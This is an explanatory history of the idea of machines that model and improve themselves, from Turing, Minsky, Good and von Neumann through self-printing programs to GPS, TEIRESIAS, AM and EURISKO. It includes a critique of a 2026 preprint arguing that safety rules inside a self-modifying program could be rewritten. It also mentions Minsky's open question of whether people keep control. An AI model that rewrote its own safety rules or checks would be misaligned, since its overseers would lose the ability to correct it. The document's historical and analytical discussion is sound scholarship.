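# Machines that understand themselves: an idea in artificial intelligence from 1950 to the present

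## What the founders of AI meant by a machine that understands itself

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that would count as intelligent if a person did them. Since the 1950s, some AI researchers have pursued a machine that has a model of its own workings, reasons about that model, and uses what it finds to work better. In this literature, "understanding itself" usually means only this. The model may be crude or partly wrong, and whether such a machine would have any inner experience is a separate question.

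Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, described the idea in a magazine article of September 1966, in a passage reprinted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. To improve itself substantially, Minsky wrote, a program would need "at least a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving process" and some ability to recognise an improvement when it found one. He saw no inherent reason why a machine should lack either. Given a model of its own workings, it could apply its problem-solving power to improving itself. He judged the programs of the day, among them a checkers player and a program that solved algebra problems stated in English, "not quite smart enough" to do this, because they could improve only programs much simpler than themselves.

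A program that works on itself has a subject exactly as complicated as itself, so a program that can handle only much simpler things cannot work on itself. Minsky expected a "rapid evolutionary process" once some program could, and he left open whether people would keep control of the machines. He also predicted that as the machine improved both itself and its model of itself, the phenomena called consciousness, intuition and intelligence would begin to appear. He gives no argument for this prediction in the lines quoted in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015).

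Turing had raised this possibility sixteen years earlier, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The paper works through a list of things that sceptics thought no machine would ever do, one of which was to "be the subject of its own thought". Turing replied in terms of a machine's "subject matter" rather than its thought. If a machine is solving the equation x² − 40x − 11 = 0, people who work with it will naturally call the equation its subject matter at that moment. In this sense, he wrote, a machine "undoubtedly can be its own subject matter". It might help to write its own programs or predict the effects of changes to its structure. It could also observe the results of its behaviour and adjust its programs to serve some purpose better. Turing expected all of this to be possible in the near future.

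Turing's confidence rested on the fact that a digital computer keeps its instructions in the same store as its data, and in the same form. In his example, the ten digits 6809430217 are an order to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and leave the result in the latter. The final 17 specifies the operation. Those ten digits are also a number in the store, so another instruction can read them or overwrite the 17, and the machine will then do something else the next time it reaches that instruction. A computer therefore needs nothing extra to have access to its own program. Turing had less to say about how it would know which digits are worth changing.

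In August 1955 two mathematicians, John McCarthy and Minsky, joined Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories in asking for money for a two-month summer study. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave the field its name and listed seven aspects of the problem, the fifth of which was self-improvement. They wrote, in three sentences, that a truly intelligent machine will probably carry out activities best described as self-improvement, that some schemes for this exist and deserve further study, and that the question can probably be "studied abstractly as well". They did not name any of the schemes or define their terms. The fourth item, on the size of calculations, is much more developed. There they explained what makes a problem well defined (a machine can test whether a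 proposed answer is valid) and pointed to partial results by Shannon and McCarthy, whereas for self-improvement they offered only the expectation that an abstract study was possible.

The longer version of the proposal includes research plans from each of the four, and two of these are relevant to self-models. McCarthy wanted an artificial language that a computer could use on problems requiring "conjecture and self-reference". He argued that English, unlike the formal languages of the time, lets its user refer to himself and make statements about his progress on the problem he is working on. Minsky planned a machine that would build an abstract model of its environment and try out solutions inside the model before acting. That model did not include the machine itself. Minsky sketched a theory of self-models in 1965, and by 1966 he had included the machine in the model.

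Little came of the fifth item that summer. In McCarthy's *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), a short memoir he wrote without checking documents, the only participants with results from running programs are Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, who had a program that proved theorems in logic, and Arthur Samuel, who had one that learned checkers. "Minsky and I had theories," McCarthy added. The results he recalled include a geometry prover and the beginnings of the programming language Lisp, but nothing on self-improvement in the abstract.

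### An explosion without self-knowledge

The British statistician I. J. Good, often cited with Turing and Minsky as a source of the same idea, argued from a different premise. His essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, in a volume copyrighted 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

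Irving John Good's argument that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one requires the machine to be a skilled engineer, but not to understand itself. In Good's account, people build the first such machine without a working theory of their own brains. The machine could likewise design a successor on quite different principles without having a description of itself. Good had made the argument by 1959, in a report where the machine need only be "good enough" before people put it to work designing an even better one.

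The argument requires each gain in intelligence to be large enough to produce the next. Yampolskiy recounts that the philosopher David Chalmers later made this assumption explicit: an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. Yampolskiy illustrates how the assumption can fail with a program that makes other programs faster and that someone then applies to its own code. The first pass might speed it up by 20 per cent and the second by 3 per cent, and a few passes later the gain is zero. If the gains kept shrinking at that rate, the program would end up about a quarter faster than it began, having improved itself without causing an intelligence explosion.

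### Four abilities in one chess program

These texts do not distinguish between several abilities that a machine could have separately. An invented chess program can illustrate the differences. It has one rule for choosing a move. It looks three turns ahead (its own move, the reply, its own next move), adds up the values of the remaining pieces, counting a queen as 9 and a pawn as 1, and plays the move that guarantees the best balance. The program stores this rule in memory as text that it can read and overwrite.

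If the program can print the rule on request, it has a *self-description*, a text inside it that describes what it is. But it might still have no means of drawing conclusions from the rule.

Now suppose that the program loses several games and reviews them alongside the text of its rule. It finds that it kept taking defended pawns with its queen on the third turn. The rule counted the pawn but not the loss of the queen on the fourth turn, which was beyond the search. The program concludes that its rule overrates captures at the edge of the search. That conclusion is about the rule and would hold for any position. AI researchers call reasoning about the task, here the position, the *object level*, and reasoning about that reasoning the *meta level*. A system that can represent its own reasoning, examine it, and change how it proceeds as a result is capable of *reflection*.

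A program that correctly diagnoses its own fault may still fail to improve itself. The obvious repair for the chess program is to keep looking past the third turn until the captures stop. This makes the count more accurate, but each move takes longer, and with a clock running the program may have to cut its ordinary search to two turns and so play worse than before. Improvement can also happen without diagnosis. Turing described a "child-machine" in which a punishment signal makes whatever has just happened less likely to recur and a reward signal makes it more likely, and such a machine needs no description of itself. A program can also modify itself without improving. Yampolskiy notes that some computer viruses rewrite their own code only to escape detection. *Recursive self-improvement* requires more than any of these, because the change must also make the system better at making further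 changes. The repaired chess program at best plays better chess, but it is no better at finding faults in rules.

The last issue is *grounds to trust the result*. The program could play a hundred games against its old version. Suppose there are no draws and the new rule wins 55 games. If the two versions were equally strong, the new one would still win at least 55 games in nearly one match out of five, so this is weak evidence. Winning 550 games out of a thousand would be strong evidence. But even a long match measures only how well the program plays chess. If the program also rewrites the part of itself that runs the matches and decides which rule to keep, an error there will let later errors through, and the match scores may never show it.

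The founders asked for different things. Turing's machine already had a description of itself, because its program was held in the same store as its data, and he expected useful changes to follow. The Dartmouth proposal named improvement as a goal but did not specify how to achieve it. Good's argument requires a machine that can design better machines, but that machine needs neither self-description nor reflection. Only Minsky made understanding a condition of substantial improvement. He also required the program to recognise an improvement, and so came closest to asking for grounds for trust.

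### Proof, soundness and formal analysis

Proving something about the new rule is one way to get firmer grounds than a match, but it takes some vocabulary from logic. A *formal system* is a fixed set of starting statements, called axioms, together with rules for deriving further statements mechanically. For example, a small formal system might have the axioms 0 < 1, 1 < 2 and 2 < 3, and a single rule that derives a < c from a < b and b < c. The rule derives 0 < 2 from 0 < 1 and 1 < 2, and then 0 < 3 from 0 < 2 and 2 < 3. This sequence of statements is a *proof* of 0 < 3, and a machine can check it without using the meaning of "<".

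A system is *sound* if everything it proves is true. The little system is sound when "<" means "is less than". If we add the axiom 3 < 0, we can use the same rule to derive 0 < 0, which is false even though each step is still correct. Checking a proof therefore shows that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms are true.

Turing used this distinction to say what a learning machine might safely change. He imagined a machine with a complete system of logical inference built in. The rules of such a system permit a very large number of next steps at any moment, so the machine also needs instructions about the order in which to apply them, such as a ban on using a method after another has proved quicker. The machine might learn some of these instructions from experience. Turing wrote that the choice of order makes the difference between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner",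 but it does not affect whether the reasoning is sound. In the toy system, someone who wants to derive 0 < 3 will do better to start from an axiom with 0 on the left. Starting elsewhere may waste time but can never produce 0 < 0. A machine that revises only its meta-level instructions may therefore become slow, but it avoids the risk of deriving falsehoods that comes with revising its axioms or rules of inference.

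Turing also answered an objection to any account of self-change. If a machine's rules are supposed to describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it, how can they change? He replied that the deepest rules stay fixed and that learning alters only less pretentious ones, with "an ephemeral validity", and he suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel. In the chess program, the text of the move rule can change while the machinery that reads and executes it stays the same. He also thought that learned processes cannot be a hundred per cent certain, because if they were, the machine could never unlearn them.

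A *formal analysis* of a system states definitions and assumptions and derives theorems about the system from them. One theorem in Turing's paper already concerned machines that answer questions about machines. Suppose a machine M is given a description of another machine and asked, "Will this machine ever answer 'Yes' to any question?" For some descriptions, M must answer wrongly or never answer. The usual proof constructs a machine D that contains a copy of M and has access to D's own description. Whatever question D is asked, it first asks M whether D will ever answer "Yes". If M answers "No", D answers "Yes", and if M answers "Yes", D never answers, so M is wrong in both cases.

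Turing brought up the result to deny that it places human minds above machines. He did not connect it with his remark, a few pages later, that a machine could predict the effect of alterations in its own structure. The two are compatible because the theorem rules out a machine that answers every question of this kind correctly, but a machine can still be right in many particular cases, such as the chess program's discovery about captures.

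The nearest thing to a definition of self-improvement in these early texts is in Good's *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the printed form of a lecture at IBM. Good wrote that an organisation with an aim and a procedure for pursuing it learns if it modifies the procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve it. The method of modification is itself a procedure, of "type II", and improving that method is learning of type II. Higher types are defined in the same way. Good proved nothing about this hierarchy, but he saw that a proof would have to address how a machine could recognise that it had improved its methods of classifying things. He had an answer for data that form clusters of points in space, where a formula measures how cleanly a method separates the clusters. For anything more general, he wanted a measure of how simple a description is.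 Lacking one, he relied on "a feeling of aesthetic pleasure" in simple and cogent hypotheses, for which the machine would need some equivalent.

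## How a machine can contain a model of itself

Minsky's condition for a self-improving program was that it have a model of its own workings. This raises the questions of what such a model would be and how it could fit inside the program. Minsky had worked on these questions since about 1954, and in 1965 he published *Matter, Mind and Models*, a short paper he had revised many times and still did not consider finished.

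In Minsky's definition, an object A* is a model of an object A, for an observer B, to the extent that B can use A* to answer questions about A that interest B. Being a model is therefore a relation among A*, A and B. A street map is a model of a city for a driver who wants to know where to turn, but not for an engineer looking for a water main. Minsky warned that without B, the definition becomes circular or depends on vague talk of "essential features".

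Suppose a machine or a person, M, can answer questions about the world without trying things out. Minsky says that M then has an internal model of the world, W*. Because the world includes M, W* can include a model of M, which he calls M*. To answer broad questions about its own nature, M has to make general statements about M*, and for that it needs a model of M*, called M**.

| Model | What it models | A question M can answer with it |
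|---|---|---|
| W* | the world | How far away is the door? |
| M* | M itself | How tall am I? |
| M** | M's self-model | What kind of thing am I? |

Minsky used this scheme to explain why people give confused answers about mind and body. He observed that a person's model of the world has roughly two parts, one for mechanical and geometrical matters, such as whether a box will fit through a door, and one for goals, meanings and social matters, such as who left the box there and why. The self-model divides in the same way, into a physical body and a bearer of wishes and beliefs. When asked what kind of thing he is, a person answers from M**, which describes a self-model in two parts, so he says that he has a mind as well as a body. He explains the connection between them badly because the boundary is blurred and the connections are too complicated to describe.

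Minsky expected intelligent machines to be as confused and stubborn as people about how mind relates to matter. A machine that plans needs a special model of its own goals and resources, and he saw no useful way to merge that model with the one it uses for simple external objects. He did not think that a complete science of the mind would remove this division. Chemistry remains a separate subject because quantum theory is too remote from most practical chemical problems, and he thought neurophysiology would be too remote from everyday explanations of what people do. A machine might therefore insist that its mind is distinct from its hardware, but its conviction would be evidence only about its self-model. This is conjecture, because Minsky had no such machine to question. His argument also gives no reason to expect the confusion in a machine whose self-model lacks this division.

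Minsky acknowledged that he could not say how to tell which questions need M's models of its models, or whether W**, the model of W*, is part of W*. In one sense W** must contain W*, because it runs W* as a subroutine, but in a more ordinary sense W* contains W**. He concluded that "contained in" is too crude a notion to describe how parts of programs relate, and that his notion of a model was too crude to support a technical theory.

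### Why the regress stops

If M contains a complete model of itself, that model must include a model of the model, and so on without end. Minsky replied that a self-model can leave things out, and that the model inside it can be empty. The chess program's note that its rule overrates captures at the edge of the search is a useful self-model, although it contains nothing about itself. Minsky also denied that a complete self-model leads to paradox. He wrote that one can construct a Turing machine (Turing's abstract computer, with a finite set of rules and an unlimited tape) that prints an entire description of itself and also carries out any other computation.

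The mathematician John von Neumann had addressed a physical version of this regress in lectures in 1948 and 1949. Living things reproduce, and today's organisms descend from much simpler ones. Yet machines seem able to build only machines simpler than themselves. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of it as well as instructions for building it.

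Von Neumann imagined an automaton floating among a large supply of elementary parts, such as switches, girders, muscles that contract, and tools that weld or cut. It has three components:

- The constructor, A, takes a coded description of any machine X and builds X from the loose parts, using up the description as it goes.
- The copier, B, takes any description and turns it into two copies, without acting on what it describes.
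- The controller, C, switches A and B on in the right order and joins and separates the results.

The automaton A + B + C now receives a description of A + B + C. The controller starts the copier, which makes two copies of the description. It then starts the constructor, which uses up one copy in building a new A + B + C. The controller attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases them together. The offspring has everything the parent had at the start. If the copier makes three copies, the parent also keeps one and can repeat the process.

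The regress stops because the description covers A, B and C but not itself. The automaton uses the description twice, first as instructions for building the offspring and then as an object to copy, so that the offspring has a description too. The definition is not circular, because von Neumann specified how A, B and C treat any X before he chose A + B + C as X.

He also explained why the automaton should copy itself from a description, which doesn't change during reading, and not by inspecting its own parts. To find out what state a part is in, the automaton has to stimulate it and observe the reaction. In a working machine, the stimulus may spread and change other parts before the automaton reaches them.

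The design allows for inheritance. Suppose the description also covers a device D, which plays no role in reproduction. A random change in the D part of the description gives offspring with an altered D, and they pass the alteration on. A random change in the part that describes A, B or C usually gives offspring that cannot reproduce. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, describes reproduction and evolution in von Neumann's work as "a means to an end", the end being complex automata that solve real problems.

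He concluded that there is a "critical size" of what he called complication, by which he roughly meant the ability to do difficult things. Below this size, automata can build only simpler automata, and above it they can build others at least as complicated as themselves. He admitted that he had no proper definition or measure of complication, and he guessed, without a calculation, that the minimum was millions of parts. The construction supports the weaker claim that an automaton need not always build something simpler than itself. He later began a fully detailed version on a grid of identical cells, each with 29 possible states, but left it unfinished. Arthur Burks, who edited the manuscript, showed how to complete the design.

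### A program that prints its own text

The same trick works in one line of an ordinary programming language. In Python, `print('hello')` prints the word between the quotation marks. For a program to print itself this way, the quoted text would have to be the whole program, including the quotation marks, which is impossible because a part of a text is shorter than the whole.

The way out is to store a template of the program with a gap in it, and then fill the gap with the template. Python writes the gap as `%r` and fills it with a text in quotation marks. The expression `s % s` means "fill the gap in s with s itself", and inside a template a double `%%` comes out as a single `%`. This gives the program

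```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The first instruction stores the template under the name `s`. The second prints the template up to the gap (`s = `), then the whole template in quotation marks, then the rest of the template (`; print(s % s)`). The output is the program, character for character. Like von Neumann's description, the template is used once as instructions and once as material to copy.

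Printing is only one thing a program can do with its text. The next program gives its own text the name t and then counts the characters:

```
s = 's = %r; t = s %% s; print(len(t))'; t = s % s; print(len(t))
```

It prints 65, which is its own length. Any other computation on t could take the place of the counting.

The general result is the second recursion theorem of the American logician Stephen Kleene. Kleene stated and proved it in 1938, in two lines of a short note and without drawing attention to it, according to *Kleene's amazing second recursion theorem* (2010), a survey by the logician Yiannis Moschovakis. Let f be any computable procedure that takes two inputs, z and x. Then there is a program e such that, for every input x,

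e(x) = f(e, x).

The left side of the equation runs e on the input x, and the right side applies f to x and the text of e. So for any computation that takes a program's text and an input, there is a program that performs it on its own text and that input.

The proof, which Moschovakis gives in four lines, relies on a mechanical procedure S that takes a two-input program q and a value a, and writes a program S(q, a) that behaves like q with its first input fixed at a. Given f, let p be a program that computes f(S(t, t), x) on inputs t and x, and let e be S(p, p). Running e on x is the same as running p on p and x, which gives f(S(p, p), x), or f(e, x). In the Python program, p corresponds to the template and S(t, t) to `s % s`.

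### Simulating oneself on a question

A program that has its own text can run it if it also has an interpreter, a program that takes the text of any program and an input and carries out the instructions step by step. Minsky pointed out that a machine can use an interpreter and its own description to calculate what it would do in a hypothetical situation.

A program might accept requests such as "double 7" and "predict double 7". For "double 7", it prints 14. For "predict double 7", it reconstructs its own text from a stored template, runs that text in the interpreter on the request "double 7", and reports that the simulated copy printed 14. If a programmer changes the rule from doubling to tripling in both the program and the template, the prediction becomes 21, whereas a stored note reading "I double numbers" would be wrong.

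The request "predict predict double 7" also works. The simulated copy runs its own simulation, and each level removes one "predict", so the process ends. But a program that handled every request by first simulating itself on the same request would never reply, so a self-simulating program usually has a limit of T steps, after which it stops the simulation and uses whatever it has.

### Where self-prediction fails

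Turing's theorem about machines that answer questions about machines, described above, also limits what a program can predict about itself. For example, a program could receive an announcement that a lamp will be "on" or "off" and then set the lamp the opposite way. Anyone who has read the program and knows the announcement can predict the lamp's state perfectly if they keep the prediction from the program, but any prediction announced to the program will be false.

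The lamp program could also contain the predictor and do the opposite of what it predicts, as in the proof of Turing's theorem. Kleene's theorem ensures that the program can access its own text, as the proof requires. A predictor that always finishes is wrong here too. A predictor that works by faithful simulation never finishes, because simulating the lamp program includes simulating the predictor. If it is limited to T steps, it returns no answer, and the program does whatever its author specified for that case, perhaps leaving the lamp off. An outside observer with more time could have predicted this, because the difficulty arises only when the prediction feeds back into the behaviour.

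In 1950, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a predicting machine could not fully predict its own future, even in a world that obeyed classical mechanics exactly. One of his reasons was that the machine would need information about its own present state, and taking in that information would change the state.

Self-simulation also takes time. Suppose that an interpreter spends ten steps on each step it simulates, and that a program starts simulating its own run from the beginning. After 1,000 steps it has reproduced its first 100, and within those 100 the simulated copy has reproduced the first 10. The simulation is then 900 steps behind the program, and it falls further behind as the program runs. In the extreme case, Minsky said, a machine that tried to analyse precisely what it was doing at each moment "would never get past the first step". He added that it could still examine a recorded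 earlier state in full detail, given enough memory, or understand the general principles on which it works.

Those principles can sometimes give a result faster than simulation. A program that is about to add 3 to a total a million times can work out the result with one multiplication. Without such a shortcut, a program can still simulate a task in advance. A chess program that takes a second to choose a move can use ten seconds of its opponent's time to simulate its answer to one likely reply.

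Some questions about programs cannot be answered by any general method, however much time is available. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. He proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

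No machine can decide, for example, whether any given program doubles every number. For any machine Q, we can write a program that receives a number n, runs Q on more and more questions for longer and longer, and prints 2n if Q ever answers "Yes". This program doubles every number if Q answers "Yes" to some question, and otherwise prints nothing. A machine that could check every program for doubling could therefore also determine, for every Q, whether Q ever answers "Yes", which Turing had shown no machine can do.

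The same reasoning applies to properties such as "computes the right answer more often than my present version", so it also limits any program designed to judge every possible revision of itself. A checker can still decide what a program does within T steps by running it. It can also decide every case in some restricted class of programs, or answer "undecided" whenever it has no proof. The theorem does not apply to a chess program that must move within a fixed number of steps, because chess has finitely many positions and someone could in principle check them all, though in practice there are too many.

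### Having the text and understanding it

The program that prints 65 can read every character of itself and uses this ability to find its length. In *Machine Self-Reference*, the computer scientist John Case draws the distinction with a robot that has a transparent front and stands before a mirror. The robot can see its whole mechanism and copy it onto a board, so it has a complete self-model. Case calls this model "low level" and notes that the robot uses it in whatever ways its builders provided for.

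Minsky's three-place relation helps explain what a program's text lacks as a model of the program. The text, with an interpreter, is an excellent model for answering "What would I do in this position?" but a poor one for answering "Why do I keep losing my queen?" because it contains nothing about lost queens. The chess program found its answer by comparing its rule with the games it had lost. That answer is a general statement about the rule, of the kind Minsky assigned to M**, and it leaves out almost every detail of the program.

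Von Neumann suspected that the gap widens as machines become more complicated. He told an audience in 1949 that a description of what a simple automaton does is shorter than its wiring diagram, but that for something like the visual part of the brain, the wiring diagram might be the simplest description. He cited a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel in support. Gödel later guessed that von Neumann meant that no procedure predicts everything a universal computer will do, so a complete account of its behaviour could only be an endless list of cases. The computer's program is still a finite text, which the computer can print.

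### A claim that lasting self-improvement needs self-simulation

In the July 2026 preprint *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang build a theory of self-improvement on Kleene's theorem. Their program reads its own text and simulates itself for at most T steps. An evaluator judges the record of the simulated run, and a modifier uses that judgement to write the next version of the program, which then runs. They call the capacity for self-simulation "introspection", a term the logician Nigel Cutland had already used for a self-simulating program. They conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself recursively only if it starts with this architecture.

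Such a program can be proved to exist, but not by the equation Zhang and colleagues give for it. Let g be the whole procedure of simulating, judging and modifying, so that g(e) is the revised version of e. Zhang and colleagues apply a variant of Kleene's theorem to obtain a program ω that computes the same function as g(ω). Revising ω therefore does not change its behaviour, just as a chess program of this kind would revise itself and then play exactly as before. Setting f(z, x) = g(z) in the form of the theorem given earlier repairs the argument, because it yields a program that prints the revised version of its own text.

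Their definitions do not support their next claim, that a program of this kind can reach every possible program text through some sequence of self-modifications. A program's next version depends only on its present text, including the modifier it contains, so each program has only one sequence of successors. A program whose modifier returns the text unchanged satisfies their definition but never changes. The proof avoids this problem by introducing new modifiers from outside, including one that prints the desired text. It shows that the architecture can accommodate any modifier, but not that a given program will acquire it.

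This affects their conclusion about safety. They argue that no safety rule written inside such a program is secure, because some sequence of changes would rewrite it, and that the rule must therefore be stored where the program cannot write. An external barrier may be prudent, but a program keeps its rule for as long as it runs if its modifier alters only an unrelated region, and never the modifier itself or the rule.

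Their argument that the architecture is necessary rests on two stated assumptions, that nobody supplies the system with its own text and that the system itself computes every change. They infer that a system able to rewrite any region of itself must be able to produce its complete text, and so must hold a description of itself and something to expand it. The inference also requires the system to write out a whole new text for each change, which Turing's machine does not do when it overwrites the 17 at the end of an instruction and leaves everything else in place. Even where the inference holds, it shows that the system needs a description and an interpreter of that description, but not that it needs to simulate itself.

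The result about foresight is sound. It uses Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can decide, for every possible successor, whether that successor meets a given standard of performance. Zhang and colleagues respond by judging only what happens within T steps. They also argue that their program, with a different evaluator and modifier, matches the Gödel machine, which changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile.

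They base the threshold on an analogy with von Neumann's critical size and label it a conjecture. They have no measure of how much self-modelling a system needs, just as von Neumann had no measure of complication, and they say it is unresolved whether their results apply to present language models. The analogy also counts against them. They exclude random mutation by assumption and class it with von Neumann's degenerative case. But his self-reproducing automata, none of which simulates itself, were above the critical size, and he expected random changes to their descriptions to produce more complicated descendants.

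## Programs that revised their own problem-solving methods

A program that can simulate itself can find out what it will do, but Minsky also wanted a program to find and repair faults in its method. Between the late 1950s and the early 1980s, researchers built or proposed several programs meant to do some of this. For each, they had to decide which part of the method to put in a form the program could read and change, and who would judge the result.

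### The General Problem Solver's table of differences

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had brought a working theorem prover to the Dartmouth summer, began the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. They separated its general method from its knowledge of any one subject. For each subject a programmer supplied the *objects* (in logic, formulas), the *operators* that turn one object into another, and the *differences* that can exist between two objects. A table then stated which operators affect which differences. Part of the table for logic amounts to this:

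| Difference | Example | Operator to try |
|---|---|---|
| Position | "A and B" against "B and A" | swap the two parts |
| Connective | "if A then B" against "not-A or B" | rewrite "if" as "or" |
| Number | "A or A" against "A" | drop the repetition |

GPS compares the current object with the goal object, picks the most important difference, and looks up an operator that affects that difference. If the operator cannot be applied to the current object, GPS uses the same method on the smaller problem of changing the object so that the operator applies.

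In one problem, GPS had to turn "R and (if not-P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". It first detected that R was on the wrong side and swapped the two parts. The bracket still contained "if" instead of "or", a difference of connective. The first operator in the table for this difference did not fit, and making it fit would have meant removing another difference of connective, so GPS abandoned it as no easier than the original problem. The next operator turned the bracket into "(P or Q)". This left only a difference of position inside the bracket, which a second swap removed to complete the derivation.

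The efficiency of GPS's search depends heavily on which differences the programmer supplies. If the only difference were "the formulas are not the same", every operator would affect it, so the table would list every operator at every step and GPS would search blindly. With the finer differences, the table rules out most operators before GPS tries anything.

Newell, Shaw and Simon saw that GPS could fill in the table on its own if it were given the differences. The two sides of the swapping rule, "A and B" and "B and A", differ in the position of their terms, so a program that compares them can conclude that the rule affects position. They thought such a program would not be difficult to write. Finding the differences is harder, because a list of operators does not show which features of a formula are worth noticing.

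Newell and Simon (1959) took up this harder task in *A Variety of Intelligent Learning in a General Problem Solver*, a RAND Corporation report that appeared in a book in 1960 with Shaw as an additional author. They proposed treating the search for good differences as another problem for GPS to solve. The objects would be sets of differences, and the operators would change a set, for example by adding or removing a difference. GPS would compare its current set with a specification of a good set, and the ways in which the current set fell short would be the differences at this level. In the example above, the shortcoming would be that one difference has every operator attached to it, and the remedy would be to replace that difference with narrower ones.

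In this proposal, GPS applies its ordinary problem-solving ability to its own method, as Minsky later asked programs to do. This structure has a limit, because GPS needs a second table to work on sets of differences. That table connects the faults of a set to ways of changing it, and people have to write it. GPS could in principle work on the second table using a third, but at some level it must start from a table it did not make. It also needs a standard for judging a set of differences. Checking only the table itself takes little computation, but a tidy table may still omit the one difference needed to solve a hard problem.

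The evidence suggests that this scheme was never implemented. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes a running version routine by routine. Only two subjects were finished, logic and a river-crossing puzzle. Trigonometry was not, although the designers had published a derivation for it in 1959. Anyone adding a subject had to provide the routine that compares objects, the order of importance of the differences, and the table of connections, which are largely the things GPS was supposed to find for itself. Newell mentions the work on learning only as one of several papers that had discussed GPS, and he lists no routine for improving a set of differences. Three years after the proposal appeared, the documented program solved logic problems using differences that its programmers had chosen, though somebody may have run part of the scheme as a separate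 experiment.

### TEIRESIAS and the shape of its own rules

In the 1970s, many AI researchers turned from general methods to expert systems, programs with a large stock of specialist knowledge. One of the best known was MYCIN, built at Stanford University, which recommended treatment for bacterial infections. It had several hundred rules of the form "if the patient and the culture have these features, there is evidence of this strength that the organism is of this kind". With so many rules, it was hard to see what the program already contained or how a new rule would affect it.

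Randall Davis wrote TEIRESIAS to let a physician correct a rule-based program such as MYCIN without a programmer. He described it in his 1976 Stanford thesis and in papers over the next few years. The physician watches a consultation and objects to a conclusion. TEIRESIAS traces the conclusion back through the rules that produced it, until the physician finds a rule that is wrong or notices that one is missing. The physician then types a new rule in restricted English, and TEIRESIAS translates it and runs the case again. This depends on the rules being stored as data, so that TEIRESIAS can examine the same rules MYCIN runs and find which features each one mentions.

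Davis used this access in two ways. The first was the *meta-rule*, a rule about which other rules to use. In one of his examples, if a patient has a pelvic abscess, there is moderate evidence that rules mentioning one family of bacteria in their conditions should be tried before rules mentioning another. In another example, if a culture came from a site that is not normally sterile, certain rules that rely on earlier organisms will be useless. In the terms used earlier, medical rules belong to the object level and meta-rules to the meta level.

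A meta-rule selects the rules it applies to by their content rather than by name. Before MYCIN uses a set of rules, it checks whether each one mentions, for example, the family of bacteria in question. Existing meta-rules can therefore cover rules that physicians add later, without anyone having to edit a list. Davis also allowed for higher levels of meta-rules, which the program can look for before it uses the meta-rules they govern.

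People wrote the meta-rules, however, and the program did not revise them. The meta-rules also could not save much time in a system of MYCIN's size, where so few rules bear on any one question that the program can try them all. They would have been more useful in a much larger system. They could reorder and exclude rules but could not change the interpreter that runs the rules. Within a few years, systems such as FOL and 3-Lisp let a program examine more of its own reasoning.

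The second use was the *rule model*, which comes closer to a self-model. TEIRESIAS grouped the existing rules by what they drew conclusions about, then calculated which features tended to appear in each group's rules and which tended to appear together. The program generated these summaries itself and updated them when the rules changed.

In a session that Davis published, an expert enters a new rule about what kind of organism may be causing an infection. The rule mentions the site of the culture and the type of infection. TEIRESIAS compares it with the model for such rules and finds that most rules mentioning these two features also mention the organism's portal of entry, the place where it entered the body. The program points this out and offers to write the missing condition. It then suggests a specific condition, that the organism entered through the gastrointestinal tract, which the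 expert can accept or refuse.

If, in a made-up example, seventeen of the twenty existing rules that mention site and infection also mention portal of entry, then a new rule that mentions the first two but leaves out the third is unusual and may be incomplete. The program needs no medical knowledge to draw this inference. It finds a pattern across its rules that no single rule contains, and uses it to improve the next one.

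For the same reason, a rule model can show what rules of a given kind usually consider, but not whether they should consider it. If physicians had left an important factor out of nearly every rule, TEIRESIAS would not flag a new rule that also omitted it, and might flag the one rule that correctly included it. Davis dealt with this by leaving the decision to the expert. TEIRESIAS could detect gaps, but a person identified the fault that started each revision, supplied the content of the new rule and made the final judgement.

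### AM, EURISKO and heuristics that edit heuristics

Douglas Lenat, another Stanford student at the time, wanted a program that did not need the expert. His 1976 thesis described AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics. It began with a little over a hundred concepts, mostly about sets and lists, and about 250 *heuristics*, rules of thumb that often help but guarantee nothing. Some heuristics were for proposing new concepts, some for finding examples, and some for judging whether a result was interesting. AM kept a list of possible tasks, worked on the most promising one, and added any new tasks that came out of it. It did not prove theorems, but it arrived at numbers, addition, multiplication and prime numbers. It also conjectured that every number is a product of primes in only one way.

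AM then slowed down. It had moved from sets to numbers but kept the same heuristics, and those that picked out interesting facts about sets often worked poorly in number theory. Lenat concluded that a program that forms new concepts also needs new heuristics. Since AM found concepts by varying old ones and testing the results, he proposed finding heuristics the same way.

Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO stored each heuristic as a record with many small labelled parts. One part held the conditions for considering the heuristic, others held the actions it took, and another held a number for its estimated worth. A heuristic could read and change any of these parts in itself or in another heuristic. One of EURISKO's first heuristics applied to any procedure that had produced some good results but had failed more than 80% of the time. Because a narrower version might work better, the heuristic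 added the task of creating such versions to the program's task list. The procedure could be a mathematical function or a heuristic, including this one.

EURISKO's best-known results come from a tournament based on the science-fiction war game Traveller. Each entrant designed a fleet within a fixed budget, following a long rule book, and the fleets then fought. EURISKO designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and used the outcomes to revise both the designs and its design heuristics. One heuristic it arrived at was that the best value for a ship's feature is often near, but not at, an extreme. Lenat's 1981 fleet had ninety-six ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and fitted with many small weapons. It won, although Lenat had never played the game in competition. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and he won again with a different fleet.

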